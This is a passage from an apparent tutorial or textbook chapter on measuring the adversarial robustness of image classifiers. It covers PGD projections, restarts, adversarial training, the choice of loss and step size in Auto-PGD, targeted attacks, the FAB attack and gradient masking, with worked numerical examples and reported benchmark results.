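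$$\Pi_2(z) = x + \varepsilon\,\frac{z-x}{\|z-x\|_2} \qquad \text{if } \|z-x\|_2 > \varepsilon$$

If the limit is 0.5 and the perturbation's L2 norm has grown to 0.8, the projection multiplies every entry by 0.625. The ball of allowed images stays centered on the original image. If the attack centered it on the current image instead, the perturbation could grow arbitrarily large over many steps.

The result must also be a valid image, with every value between 0 and 1, so a pixel at 0.98 can rise by only 0.02 even if ε is larger. For ℓ∞ attacks, the two limits combine into one interval per coordinate, from max(0, x_i − ε) to min(1, x_i + ε), and clipping to it gives the exact projection. For ℓ2 attacks, a common shortcut is to shrink the perturbation into the ball, then clip the pixels. Clipping only moves values back toward the original, so the result stays in the ball, though it may not be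 the closest allowed point.

An evaluator can easily forget to clip pixels to their valid range. The short PGD program in *From adversarial examples to training robust models*, an online tutorial, clips the perturbation to the ℓ∞ ball but not the pixels, so the attack can push a black pixel below the minimum valid value. This attack searches a larger set of images than the evaluation allows, so the errors it finds do not give a lower bound on the adversarial risk for valid images unless the evaluator checks that the perturbed images lie in the valid range.

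### Random starts, restarts and the worst point found

A complete attack on one image runs as follows:

1. Pick a random starting point in the perturbation set.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current point.
3. Move by α in the direction of its sign.
4. Clip the result to the ball and to valid pixel values.
5. Save the point if the model misclassifies it or if its loss is the highest so far.
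6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 a fixed number of times, then begin a new run at step 1.

For an ℓ∞ attack, the random start usually shifts each pixel by a number drawn uniformly between −ε and ε. Two runs from the original image would follow the same path, so restarts only help if the starting points differ. The original image can also be an unusually poor place to start. According to the tutorial, a network trained against an attack with a fixed start may learn a loss that is shallow exactly at the training images but steep very close by.

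A step of fixed size can carry the image past a maximum of the loss, so the last point of a run is not always the worst, and a good implementation keeps a record of the whole run. The point with the highest cross-entropy may also be classified correctly even when another point in the run is misclassified. Suppose that at one point a ten-class model gives the true class a probability of 0.45 and a wrong class 0.55. The image is misclassified, with a cross-entropy of −ln 0.45, or about 0.80. At another point the model gives the true class 0.20 and each of the other nine about 0.09, so the image is classified correctly even though the cross-entropy is higher, at 1.61. A program that kept only the point with the highest loss would discard the adversarial example, so it should save any misclassified point, whatever its loss.

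With several restarts, an image counts as robust only if every run on it fails. If two runs each fool 30 out of 100 images, and 20 of those images are the same, together they fool 40, so the robust accuracy is 60% rather than the 70% that either run alone would give. An extra run can lower this figure but never raise it.

Running many steps and restarts takes a lot of computing time. An attack with 100 steps and 20 restarts computes 2,000 gradients per image, or 20 million for the 10,000 test images of MNIST, if it does not stop early on images it has already fooled. FGSM computes one gradient per image, or 10,000 in total.

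### PGD on a network with four inputs

This example reuses the network g(x) = |x₁ − x₂| + |x₂ − x₃| + |x₃ − x₄| + |x₄ − x₁|, which has a local maximum of 2 and a global maximum of 4. As before, an output above 3 counts as an error, and the perturbation set is the cube of inputs with coordinates between 0 and 1, so ε = 0.5 around the original input (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5). The step size is 0.1.

Each input appears in two terms, which compare it with two neighbors. If it is larger than both, raising it increases both terms, and its gradient is 2. If it is smaller than both, its gradient is −2. If it lies between them, one term grows as fast as the other shrinks, and the gradient is 0. Two starting points lead to very different results:

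| Step | First run | g | Second run | g |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.2, 0.3, 0.8, 0.7) | 1.2 | (0.2, 0.8, 0.3, 0.7) | 2.0 |
| 1 | (0.1, 0.3, 0.9, 0.7) | 1.6 | (0.1, 0.9, 0.2, 0.8) | 2.8 |
| 2 | (0, 0.3, 1, 0.7) | 2.0 | (0, 1, 0.1, 0.9) | 3.6 |
| 3 | (0, 0.3, 1, 0.7) | 2.0 | (0, 1, 0, 1) | 4.0 |

In the first run, x₁ is smaller than both its neighbors and x₃ is larger than both. The gradient is (−2, 0, 2, 0), so only these two inputs move. After two steps they reach the walls of the cube, at 0 and 1. The third step would take them to −0.1 and 1.1, but the projection puts them back. The run has found no error, and more steps would leave the loss at 2.

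In the second run, the gradient is (−2, 2, −2, 2), and all four inputs move. At the second step, the loss passes 3 and the attack has found an error. The third step reaches the global maximum.

At the center of the cube, all four inputs are equal, so g is 0 and every ReLU in the network is exactly at its bend. Software normally assigns a slope of 0 there, which makes the gradient 0. Since the sign of 0 is 0, PGD stays at the center however many steps it takes, and FGSM would return the original input unchanged. An evaluator who never used a random start would conclude that the attack could not raise the loss.

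For such a small network, we can calculate how often a random start succeeds. PGD reaches 4 when two opposite inputs both start above the other two. Of the 24 ways to order four different numbers, 8 meet this condition, so the chance is one in three. In the other 16, only the largest and smallest inputs move, and the run ends at 2. Ten independent restarts all fail with probability (2/3)^10, or about 1.7%. Nobody knows this chance in advance for a large trained network, and it may vary greatly between images.

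### Training on the output of an attack

The best-known experiments with PGD test networks that were trained on images altered by PGD. In this method, called adversarial training, the program attacks each batch of training images using the network's current weights, keeps the original labels, and then updates the weights to lower the loss on the altered images. The online tutorial trained a small MNIST network with and without adversarial training and attacked both versions at ε = 0.1. After ordinary training, the network misclassified 1.1% of unaltered test images and about 71% under PGD. After adversarial training, it misclassified 0.9% and 2.8%.

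Mądry and colleagues justified the adversarial training update with Danskin's theorem, a result about the derivative of a function defined as a maximum, but noted that ReLU networks do not meet its exact conditions. *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* gives a counterexample to the corollary they drew from the theorem. Even with the exact worst perturbation, the update can raise the adversarial loss, whatever the learning rate. Support for adversarial training therefore comes mostly from experiments, and the method works only if the attack used in training is strong enough.

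Training on FGSM images can make a network accurate on those images without protecting it from PGD at all. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* reported that such training cut the error rate on FGSM images from 89.4% to 17.9%. Mądry and colleagues later trained a wide CIFAR-10 network on FGSM images at a budget of 8/255. It correctly classified 90.3% of unaltered images and 95.1% of images altered by FGSM, but 0.0% of images altered by PGD. In the terms of Uesato and colleagues, the network's obscurity to FGSM was 95.1 percentage points.

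It is suspicious when a network is more accurate under attack than without one. FGSM computes its perturbation from the true label, so the perturbation can contain information about the label that the network learns to use, an effect called label leaking. Mądry and colleagues attribute it to the very restricted set of examples that FGSM produces, which the network can learn.

The loss can remain high elsewhere even if it is low at the FGSM image. Suppose the loss along the line from an image, at t = 0, to its FGSM image, at t = 1, is 4t(1 − t), which rises from 0 to 1 at the midpoint and falls back to 0. FGSM follows the initial slope and jumps to t = 1, where the loss is 0, while an attack with small steps climbs to the maximum in the middle. Training on the FGSM image alone does not lower that maximum. This is the sharply curved solution that Tramèr and colleagues predicted. When ε is small,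 the loss is often close enough to linear throughout the ball that FGSM finds nearly the same images as PGD, which makes it a reasonable attack to train against.

One-step training remains attractive because each weight update takes two gradient computations, compared with eight for training with a seven-step attack. *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness* (You and Lee, 2025) reviews this line of work, known as fast adversarial training. Its characteristic failure is catastrophic overfitting, in which a network's robustness to PGD drops sharply during training while it still resists the one-step attack. Remedies include random noise before the step, step sizes that adapt to the loss, and penalties that keep the gradient's direction similar at nearby points. Developers cannot use a one-step attack to check whether any of these remedies has worked.

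### The maxima that PGD finds

Small ReLU networks can trap PGD at half the true maximum. Mądry and colleagues tested PGD on larger networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10, some with ordinary and some with adversarial training. From random starting points, the loss rose consistently and leveled off after a few steps. When they ran PGD from 100,000 starting points per image on five images from each dataset, the final losses for each image fell in a narrow range with no extreme outliers. These losses were much lower on the adversarially trained networks.

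The runs ended at different points, about as far apart as two random points in the ball would be. For a CIFAR-10 image at 8/255, that is a straight-line distance of about 1.4. The directions from the original image to two of these final points were nearly at right angles. The loss dipped between two maxima but stayed well above the loss at a random point. The ball around an image therefore seems to contain many separate maxima with similar loss.

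From this, Mądry and colleagues conjectured that PGD is in effect a universal first-order adversary, meaning that no method using only the values and gradients of the loss will find much better maxima than PGD does. If so, a network trained to resist PGD should resist all first-order attacks. They compared this to modern cryptography, which promises security only against adversaries with limited computing power. They considered the restriction to first-order methods mild because nearly all optimization in machine learning relies on such methods.

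If only one starting point in a million leads to a much higher maximum, 100,000 runs have about a 90% chance of missing it. Mądry and colleagues acknowledged that such isolated maxima might exist and argued only that first-order methods would have trouble finding them. In *Adversarial Robustness via Optimization Lens*, a talk on the same work, Mądry said the "key caveat" was that they had checked their attacks only from the first-order perspective. In the final version of the paper, they report a failure of this kind, in which an attack that uses no gradients showed that PGD had greatly overestimated the MNIST network's robustness in the ℓ2 ball.

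The 100,000 runs may also have been less varied than their number suggests. Tashiro, Song and Ermon (2020), in *Diversity Can Be Transferred*, measured how much the logits of a robust CIFAR-10 network differed between starting points. Uniformly random starts differ in thousands of pixel values, but their logits were only 0.38 apart on average. They then made starting points by choosing a random direction in logit space and taking two gradient steps that pushed the network's output that way. The logits of these starts were 6.41 apart on average.

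PGD's update rule may add to the uniformity. *Diversified Adversarial Attacks based on Conjugate Gradient Method* (2022) studies an attack that combines the current gradient with the previous search direction. One run of 500 steps from a fixed start succeeded on almost as many images as five runs of 100 steps from random starts, so the variety came from the step directions, not the starting points. PGD-type updates tended to move toward the same local optimum. If the update rule causes some of the agreement between PGD runs, that agreement is weaker evidence about the height of the other maxima.

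### Accuracy under PGD and under later attacks

Similar losses can still lead to different answers, since a small difference may decide whether the model is wrong. The accuracies that Mądry and colleagues reported for their adversarially trained networks fall steadily as the attack does more work:

| Attack | MNIST, ε = 0.3 | CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.8% | 87.3% |
| FGSM | 95.6% | 56.1% |
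| PGD, 7 steps | – | 50.0% |
| PGD, 20 steps | – | 45.8% |
| PGD, 40 steps | 93.2% | – |
| PGD, 100 steps | 91.8% | – |
| PGD, 40 steps, 20 restarts | 90.4% | – |
| PGD, 100 steps, 20 restarts | 89.3% | – |

On CIFAR-10, 20 steps of PGD lowered accuracy by about ten percentage points more than FGSM did. On MNIST, restarts lowered accuracy more than extra steps did. Twenty runs of 100 steps found adversarial examples for about 250 more of the 10,000 test images than a single run did, even though the final losses in the landscape experiment had looked similar.

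Mądry and colleagues also released networks trained in the same way and invited others to break them. Madry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) kept a public ranking of attacks on the MNIST network in *MNIST challenge* until 2022. The network's accuracy was 96.36% under FGSM, 92.52% under one PGD run of 100 steps, and 89.62% under PGD with 50 restarts. The best entry, from August 2021, lowered it to 88.00%. The adversarial risk on these test images is therefore at least 12%. The single PGD run found an error rate of 7.48%, so it missed more than a third of the errors. PGD with 50 restarts still underestimated the risk by at least 1.62 percentage points.

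The CIFAR-10 network did slightly worse. Its reported robust accuracy was 47.04%, which *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) reduced to 44.04% by combining four attacks. Tashiro and colleagues reached 44.00% with PGD alone by using their more varied starting points. With 20 restarts and equal computing time, PGD reduced accuracy to 46.06% from ordinary random starts and to 44.45% from the new ones. Their attack is also a first-order method, so PGD with ordinary random starts was not quite the strongest first-order attack available.

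The conjecture was nearly right for these two networks. Years of work on stronger attacks lowered their scores by two or three points, although the remaining 88% and 44% are still upper bounds on robust accuracy. But the conjecture did not hold as a general rule for evaluating defenses. Croce and Hein tested 49 published models, most of which had been evaluated with PGD or something weaker, and robust accuracy fell by more than 30 points for 8 of them. They identify PGD's fixed step size and the cross-entropy loss as two causes of such overestimates.

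## Choosing the loss, the step size and the number of steps

Running PGD requires choosing a loss to maximize, a step size, a number of steps and a number of restarts. A bad choice of any of them can inflate the measured robust accuracy. The loss matters most, because if its gradient is zero, changing the step size or adding steps does not help.

### Why cross-entropy fails on confident models

Write p_i for the probability that the model gives to class i. The gradient of cross-entropy with respect to the image is

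$$\nabla_x \mathrm{CE} = (p_y - 1)\,\nabla_x z_y + \sum_{i \neq y} p_i\,\nabla_x z_i$$

A step along this gradient lowers the true class's logit and raises each of the others in proportion to its probability. When the model is almost certain of the true class, p_y is close to 1 and every other probability is close to 0, so all the coefficients are nearly zero.

A tiny gradient would be harmless in exact arithmetic, since PGD for the ℓ∞ ball uses only the gradient's sign. But neural networks usually run in single precision, which cannot store positive numbers below about 10^−45. If a three-class model gives logits (30, 10, 0) to an image of the first class, the other two probabilities are about e^−20, or 2 × 10^−9, and e^−30, or 9 × 10^−14. Single precision can store both, so PGD still has a direction to follow. But the computer already rounds the true class's probability, p_y, to exactly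 1, so the attack only raises the wrong classes' logits and no longer lowers the true one's.

Multiplying all the model's logits by 10 doesn't change its answer to any image or its adversarial examples. But the two probabilities for this image become e^−200 and e^−300, or about 10^−87 and 10^−130, and the computer stores both as 0, so the gradient is exactly zero and PGD does not move.

Croce and Hein found this failure in a CIFAR-10 network by Atzmon and colleagues (2019), which classifies 81.3% of unaltered images correctly. At a budget of 0.031, PGD on cross-entropy left its accuracy at 78.9% with every step size they tried, because nearly all entries of the gradient were zero. A loss that uses the logits directly reduced accuracy to about 40%. Dividing the logits by a constant before computing cross-entropy also made the attack far more effective.

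A network by Pang and colleagues (2020) gives an even larger gap. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (Croce and Hein, 2020), a companion paper, reports attacks on it at ε = 8/255. PGD on cross-entropy left accuracy at 90.2% with steps of either ε/10 or ε/2. Dividing the logits by a million made the gradient usable, and the same attack then reduced accuracy to 12.9% with steps of ε/10 and 2.5% with steps of ε/2.

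### Losses computed from the logits

The margin loss, which Carlini and Wagner introduced in 2017, is the negative of the margin:

$$L_{\text{margin}} = \max_{j\neq y} z_j - z_y$$

The margin loss, which is the largest wrong logit minus the true logit, is positive exactly when the model is wrong, so it tracks misclassification more directly than cross-entropy does. Its gradient is the difference between the gradients of those two logits, without the probability factors that can shrink the cross-entropy gradient. In the example, multiplying the logits by 10 changes the loss from −20 to −200 but leaves the sign of its gradient the same. The loss still depends on the scale of the logits, though, and Croce and Hein point out that extreme rescaling could in principle cause numerical trouble here too.

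They therefore proposed the difference-of-logits-ratio loss, or DLR, which divides the margin by another difference between logits:

$$L_{\text{DLR}} = -\frac{z_y - \max_{j\neq y} z_j}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}$$

Here z_(1) is the highest logit and z_(3) the third highest. For logits (30, 10, 0), DLR is −20/30, or −0.667, and for (300, 100, 0) it is −200/300, which is the same. Adding a constant to all the logits does not change it either.

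The denominator has a cost. For a correctly classified image, the gradient of DLR works out to

$$\nabla L_{\text{DLR}} = \frac{-(z_{(2)}-z_{(3)})\nabla z_{(1)} + (z_{(1)}-z_{(3)})\nabla z_{(2)} - (z_{(1)}-z_{(2)})\nabla z_{(3)}}{(z_{(1)}-z_{(3)})^2}$$

With logits of 30 for the true class, 10 for the runner-up and 0 for the third class, the three weights are in the ratio −10 to 30 to −20. The attack therefore puts twice as much weight on lowering the third class as on lowering the true class, although the third class's logit doesn't affect whether the runner-up overtakes the true class. The relative weight on the third class shrinks as the margin closes. At (20.1, 20, 0), the ratio is −20 to 20.1 to −0.1, almost the same as for the margin loss.

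Croce and Hein compared the three losses on 43 networks trained for ℓ∞ robustness. For each loss, they ran PGD with three step sizes, with and without momentum (which carries part of the previous move into the next one). Each attack had 100 steps and five restarts. They also ran Auto-PGD, their own variant, which adjusts its step size during the run. The table gives the average robust accuracy for the strongest fixed-step version, which used momentum and steps of ε/4, and for Auto-PGD:

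| Loss | Best fixed-step PGD | Auto-PGD | Networks on which Auto-PGD beat all six fixed-step versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 54.84% | 54.00% | 32 of 43 |
| Margin | 50.42% | 49.46% | 37 of 43 |
| DLR | 50.47% | 48.53% | 35 of 43 |

Replacing cross-entropy with the margin loss or DLR lowered average accuracy by more than four points, while replacing fixed steps with Auto-PGD lowered it by one or two. The results varied widely between networks. The margin loss was up to 21 points worse than DLR and at most 5 points better. Cross-entropy still works well on many ordinary adversarially trained networks. Auto-PGD lowered the accuracy of one such network, from Alayrac and colleagues (2019), to 59.86% with cross-entropy, 61.13% with the margin loss and 62.03% with DLR, the reverse of the usual order. DLR is the safest choice if an evaluator can run only one of the three, but a second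 run with cross-entropy may find errors that DLR misses.

### Attacking one wrong class at a time

All three losses are untargeted here, meaning that any wrong class counts as a success. An untargeted attack can fail by pushing towards a class it can't reach when another is within reach. Suppose "cat" is the true class, "dog" is 2 logits behind and "frog" is 3 behind. Perturbations within the ball can close the gap by at most 1.5 logits for "dog", but by up to 3.5 for "frog". An attack on the margin loss starts with "dog", the runner-up, and gets stuck half a logit short, so it misses the adversarial example that the model would classify as "frog".

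In a targeted attack, the evaluator instead picks a wrong class t and tries to raise its logit above that of the true class y. The evaluator repeats the attack for several targets, and as with restarts, one success is enough. The DLR loss needs a small change for targeted attacks. While y ranks first and t ranks third, z_y − z_t equals the denominator z_(1) − z_(3), so the loss stays at −1 and its gradient is zero. Croce and Hein's targeted version therefore uses the average of the third and fourth logits in the denominator.

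Nine targeted runs per image gave lower accuracy than five untargeted restarts of Auto-PGD on the DLR loss for 35 of 36 networks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (a similar dataset with 100 classes) and ImageNet (a large collection of photographs). The largest difference was 12.5 points, from 48.4% to 35.9%. Some of the advantage may come from having nine runs rather than five. On MNIST, however, the untargeted attack did better on six of nine networks despite having fewer runs.

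Targeted attacks are expensive when there are many classes, so several researchers have tried to get the same result from a single untargeted run. Sriramanan, Addepalli and colleagues, in *Guided Adversarial Attack for Evaluating and Enhancing Adversarial Defenses*, add a temporary term to a margin loss computed from probabilities:

$$L = \max_{j\neq y} p_j(x') - p_y(x') + \lambda\,\|p(x') - p(x)\|_2^2$$

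The extra term grows as the probabilities at the altered image x′ move away from those at the original x. Its gradient gives most weight to the classes whose probabilities have already changed most, which helps direct the attack toward a promising wrong class early on. The term's weight λ then falls to zero, so the later steps maximize only the margin.

One run of 100 steps reduced the accuracy of a network by Rice and colleagues (2020) to 57.25% with ordinary PGD, 55.99% with Auto-PGD on DLR and 53.77% with the guided attack. Attacking the five most likely wrong classes separately reduced it to 53.59%, but took five times as many steps. Sriramanan and colleagues report a similar pattern on the other nine networks they tested. However, their loss is built from probabilities, so its gradient can vanish on very confident models, as the gradient of cross-entropy does.

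In April 2026, Al-Najjar and Jelasity, in *Breaking the Trade-off between Performance and Cost with an Improved Untargeted APGD*, tried switching losses during a run. Their attack uses cross-entropy for its initial gradient and DLR for the main search. An improved version adds a few early steps that push the image away from a low-ranked class. On a recent CIFAR-10 network that classifies 92.4% of unaltered images correctly, single runs of 100 steps gave these results:

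| Attack | Robust accuracy | Time in seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | 70.28% | 272 |
| Auto-PGD, DLR | 68.23% | 276 |
| Cross-entropy, then DLR | 67.67% | 276 |
| The same with extra early steps | 67.44% | 275 |
| Auto-PGD, targeted DLR | 67.29% | 1,938 |

The mixed attack closed most of the gap with a seventh of the computation. Using the losses in the opposite order gave 69.55%, worse than DLR alone. The choice of loss therefore still matters for recent networks, even when their gradients don't vanish. On the six networks that Al-Najjar and Jelasity attacked with cross-entropy in the ℓ∞ ball, this loss overstated robust accuracy by about 3 to 6 points relative to the targeted attack.

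### Step size and Auto-PGD

A step size that is too small may prevent the attack from reaching the worst point. Twenty steps of ε/100 move each pixel by at most ε/5. The attack can cross the ball only if the step size times the number of steps is at least 2ε. Steps can also be too large. A sign step of 2ε moves every pixel with a nonzero gradient to the edge of its allowed range, wherever it started, so the attack jumps from corner to corner and never evaluates the points in between.

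No single step size suits every network. On a network by Wang and Zhang (2019), PGD on the DLR loss left an accuracy of 61.4% with steps of ε/10, 53.8% with ε/4 and 38.2% with 2ε. On one by Shafahi and colleagues (2019), PGD on cross-entropy left 44.5%, 45.6% and 48.8% with the same step sizes. The attack was therefore strongest with the largest steps on the first network and the smallest steps on the second. Using either network's best step size on the other would overstate the other's robustness.

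Auto-PGD begins with steps of 2ε, to explore the whole ball, and halves them when progress slows. Each update combines a normal PGD step with part of the previous move:

$$z^{k+1} = \Pi_S\big(x^k + \eta\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla L(x^k))\big)$$

$$x^{k+1} = \Pi_S\big(x^k + 0.75\,(z^{k+1}-x^k) + 0.25\,(x^k - x^{k-1})\big)$$

The second line is the momentum term, which keeps the large early steps from reversing direction completely each time. The step size η can change only at fixed checkpoints. Croce and Hein place the first after 22% of the run and then shorten each interval by three percentage points, down to a minimum of 6%. In a run of 100 steps, the checkpoints fall after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. At each one, the attack halves η if either of two conditions holds:

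- Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss.
- The attack did not halve η at the last checkpoint, and the highest loss found has not improved since then.

There are 19 steps between steps 22 and 41, so at least 15 must raise the loss to satisfy the 75% rule. The other condition detects cycles. If the loss repeatedly goes from 1.0 to 1.1, 1.2 and 1.3 and then drops back to 1.0, three out of four steps raise it, but it never exceeds 1.3.

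After halving η, Auto-PGD returns to the point with the highest loss so far. Smaller steps search a smaller area, so it makes sense to take them near the best point found. The user chooses only the number of steps, and with more steps, Auto-PGD automatically explores for longer before it narrows the search.

Croce and Hein compared PGD with momentum to Auto-PGD on four adversarially trained networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10. They ran PGD for 1,000 steps at each of seven fixed step sizes, from 2ε down to ε/100, and Auto-PGD with budgets of 25 to 1,000 steps. Auto-PGD reached a higher cross-entropy at every budget. With a fixed step size, the loss usually leveled off early, at a lower value, and hundreds of further steps changed it little. Running many steps therefore does not by itself show that an attack is strong.

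Auto-PGD did worse than fixed steps mainly on networks where steps of 2ε worked best. Croce and Hein suspect that the gradients of these networks are a poor guide, so that jumping between corners of the allowed region works as a partly informed random search. When such a large step size gives the lowest accuracy, the evaluator should suspect the gradients rather than simply adopt that step size.

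### How many steps are enough

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation*, measured how much a short attack can miss. They took 42 pretrained vision encoders, networks that turn an image into a list of features. Keeping the encoders' weights fixed, they trained a linear classifier on top of each to recognize 100 ImageNet classes. They then attacked the same 994 images on every encoder, in an ℓ2 ball of radius 0.25, and counted how many of the initially correct classifications stayed correct.

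One evaluation used 10 steps of PGD and another used 200. Both used five restarts at each of two step sizes, ε/4 and ε/10, and included the one-step attack as another candidate. The attacks' objective was to lower the margin between the true class and the wrong class with the highest logit on the unaltered image.

When the number of steps rose from 10 to 200, the share of images that survived the attack fell from 60.1% to 8.4% on ViT-B/16, a widely used transformer. It fell by only 2.0 percentage points on another transformer, DINO ViT-S/16, and by at least 20 points on 17 of the 42 encoders. The survival rate after 10 steps did not predict the size of the drop. The rank correlation between the two was −0.006, where 1 means identical orderings and 0 means unrelated ones.

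Huang and colleagues found a better warning in the same short evaluation. Let G be the drop in the margin that the gradient at the original image predicts for the best one-step attack. Let D_1 be the drop which that attack achieves and D_10 the drop after 10 steps of PGD. The drift is

$$\rho = \frac{D_{10} - D_1}{G}$$

Suppose the margin is 6 and the gradient predicts a drop of 5, but one step lowers the margin by 3 and ten steps lower it by 4.5. The drift is (4.5 − 3)/5 = 0.3, and the image is still classified correctly, with a margin of 1.5. When drift is high, PGD has already lowered the margin a lot by leaving the direction of the first gradient, and further steps tend to lower it more.

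Each encoder's median drift had a rank correlation of 0.811 with the number of points it later lost. Suppose an evaluator has enough compute to run the 200-step attack on only 11 of the encoders. The 11 with the highest drift are all among the 17 that lost at least 20 points. The 11 with the highest survival rates, which an evaluator might choose to check the apparent winners, include only 5 of those 17, about as many as a random choice would.

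Models with similar total drops can have very different drift. After 10 steps, the median drop relative to G differed by only 0.02 between DINO ViT-S/16 and SwinV2-Tiny. But SwinV2-Tiny's drift was higher by 0.59, because the one-step attack on it had fallen well short of the prediction and the later steps had made up the shortfall. SwinV2-Tiny went on to lose 37.4 points more than the DINO encoder.

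The correlation held up in several checks. It was 0.882 on 11 encoders that Huang and colleagues had set aside and 0.819 in an ℓ∞ ball. However, many of the 42 encoders are closely related, and when Huang and colleagues allowed for this, the 95% interval for the main result ran from 0.423 to 0.945. Drift is useful for deciding which models need a longer attack, but it is not a substitute for running one.

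Auto-PGD does not remove the problem. In one check, Auto-PGD with the cross-entropy loss left 55.5% of images correctly classified with the ConvNeXt-Small encoder after 10 steps and 28.0% after 100. Even 200 steps are not always enough. Huang and colleagues continued to 500 steps on five encoders and examined the images that were still correctly classified after 200. By step 500, 27.9% of these images were misclassified where the one-step shortfall and the drift were both large, compared with none of 478 where both were small.

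Most of these encoders had no adversarial training, and the perturbations were tiny, with an ℓ∞ limit of 0.375/255, less than half the gap between adjacent brightness levels. At the ℓ2 radius, four encoders trained for robustness did no worse under 200 steps than under 10, but their margins were so large that neither attack came close to the boundary. Extra steps do matter at the larger budgets researchers normally use for robust models, as they did for Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network.

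### Restarts and the logit-pairing defense

More steps improve a run that is heading somewhere useful, while restarts help when most starting points lead nowhere.

Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow's *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (2018) is a well-known example of a paper whose claim depended on such settings. It proposed several penalties on a network's logits during training. Clean logit pairing pushes the logits of two unaltered images toward each other, even if the images show different things. Logit squeezing keeps all the logits small. Both require little extra computation because they don't involve running an attack during training, and networks trained with them appeared to resist PGD.

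Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues attacked such networks again in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks* (2018). They used PGD, but searched over its settings and ran many random restarts. They concluded that the two penalties that take little compute only made adversarial examples harder for a gradient method to find. Adversarial logit pairing, which matches each image with its attacked version, seemed to provide some real robustness, though much less than its inventors had claimed. An evaluator who ran PGD once at its usual settings would have had no reason to doubt the original figures.

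### Searching for the smallest perturbation

PGD fixes the size of the ball and looks for the highest loss inside it. An attack can instead look for the smallest change that makes the model wrong:

$$\min_{\delta}\ \|\delta\|_p \quad \text{such that} \quad \max_{j\neq y} z_j(x+\delta) \ge z_y(x+\delta)$$

An attack can search for the smallest perturbation that makes the model misclassify an image, while keeping the pixel values valid. One such search per image gives results for every perturbation budget ε at once. If the smallest perturbations found for four images are 1/255, 3/255, 6/255 and 12/255, robust accuracy is at most 50% at a budget of 4/255 and at most 25% at 8/255. PGD would need a separate evaluation for each budget. A search that stops too early finds perturbations larger than necessary, so the resulting robust accuracies are still upper bounds.

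Croce and Hein's Fast Adaptive Boundary attack, or FAB, works this way. At the current image, it approximates each logit as a linear function. The boundary where a wrong class j ties with the true class then becomes a flat surface, at a distance of

$$d_j = \frac{|z_j - z_y|}{\|\nabla z_j - \nabla z_y\|_q}$$

For ℓ∞ perturbations, the norm in the denominator is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient difference's entries. Suppose "dog" is 2 logits behind "cat" and the norm of the gradient difference is 100, while "frog" is 3 behind and the norm is 300. The estimated distances are 2/100 = 0.02 and 3/300 = 0.01, so FAB moves toward the boundary with "frog" even though "dog" is the runner-up. Multiplying all the logits by 10 doesn't change these distances, because it multiplies both the numerator and the denominator by 10. FAB also has no step size to tune, because the estimated distance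 determines how far it moves.

One iteration proceeds as follows:

1. Find the wrong class whose approximate boundary is closest.
2. Project both the current image and the original image onto that boundary, keeping the pixels valid.
3. Move to a weighted average of the two projections, going slightly too far so as to cross the real boundary.
4. If the model is now wrong, save the image if it is the closest found so far, then move back 10% of the way toward the original.

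Including the original image in step 2 keeps the search from drifting away along the boundary. At the end, FAB searches the line between the original and the best adversarial example for a closer one.

FAB, without any rescaling, reduced accuracy to 0.3% on the network by Pang and colleagues that kept 90.2% under PGD on cross-entropy. But FAB is not always stronger than PGD. Croce and Hein compared it with fixed-step PGD on a reduced version of ImageNet, using three networks and five budgets. In the ℓ∞ ball, PGD gave a lower average accuracy, 26.9% against 27.8%, and was best or tied for best in 13 of the 15 cases. FAB also computes a gradient for every class, which becomes slow with 1,000 classes. Its targeted version avoids this by considering one wrong class at a time.

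### A worked choice of settings

Suppose an evaluator wants to test an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifier at 8/255. The classifier gives the same answer each time it sees an image, and the evaluator has its weights. The following settings are a reasonable start:

| Setting | Choice | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Check before the attack | Count the zero entries in the cross-entropy gradient | Many zeros mean that cross-entropy will fail |
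| Main loss | Targeted DLR, one run for each of the nine wrong classes | The scale of the logits does not matter, and no competitor goes untried |
| Second loss | Untargeted cross-entropy, one run | It finds more errors than DLR on some networks |
| Step size | Auto-PGD, starting at 16/255 | The best fixed step differs between networks |
| Steps | 100, then 200 and 500 on the surviving images | Short attacks can miss most of the errors |
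| Restarts | Five random starts on the surviving images | A single start may lead to a poor maximum |
| Cross-check | Targeted FAB on the surviving images | It needs no step size and uses a different search |

The targeted DLR loss requires at least four logits, so for models with two or three classes the evaluator can use the margin loss instead. The ten initial runs compute about 1,000 gradients per image, or fewer if the evaluator stops attacking each image once a run succeeds.

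Suppose that, of 10,000 test images, 5,000 survive an attack of 100 steps and 4,700 survive 200. Robust accuracy is then at most 47%, and a drop this large from 50% means the attack had not converged after 100 steps. If running 500 steps and adding restarts breaks only 10 more images, the evaluator can report 46.9% as an upper bound and has some reason to think that more of the same attack would not lower it much.

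## When gradients mislead the attack

More steps and restarts help only when the gradient is a usable guide to where the loss is high. For example, a model might round its single input x to the nearest tenth, r(x), and have a margin of 2r(x) − 1. At x = 0.56, the rounded value is 0.6 and the margin is 0.2, so the model is right. An adversary who may change x by 0.12 can move it to 0.44, which rounds to 0.4 and gives a margin of −0.2. But small changes around 0.56 leave the rounded value at 0.6, so the gradient is zero and PGD never leaves its starting point.

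Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, named this problem gradient masking. When a model's gradients are masked, they give an attacker no useful direction to follow. The model still has adversarial examples, and an attacker can often find them on a smoother version of it.

Training alone can mask gradients. Tramèr and colleagues tested an Inception v3 network for ImageNet that Kurakin and colleagues had trained against a one-step attack. With perturbations of up to 16/256, the one-step attack produced an error rate of 26.6%, while perturbations computed on a different, undefended network produced 36.3%. When the attack used half the allowed perturbation for a random step before taking its gradient step, the error rate rose to 64.8%. Two gradient steps reached only 58.3%, so near the original image, following this network's gradient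 helped the attack less than moving in a random direction.

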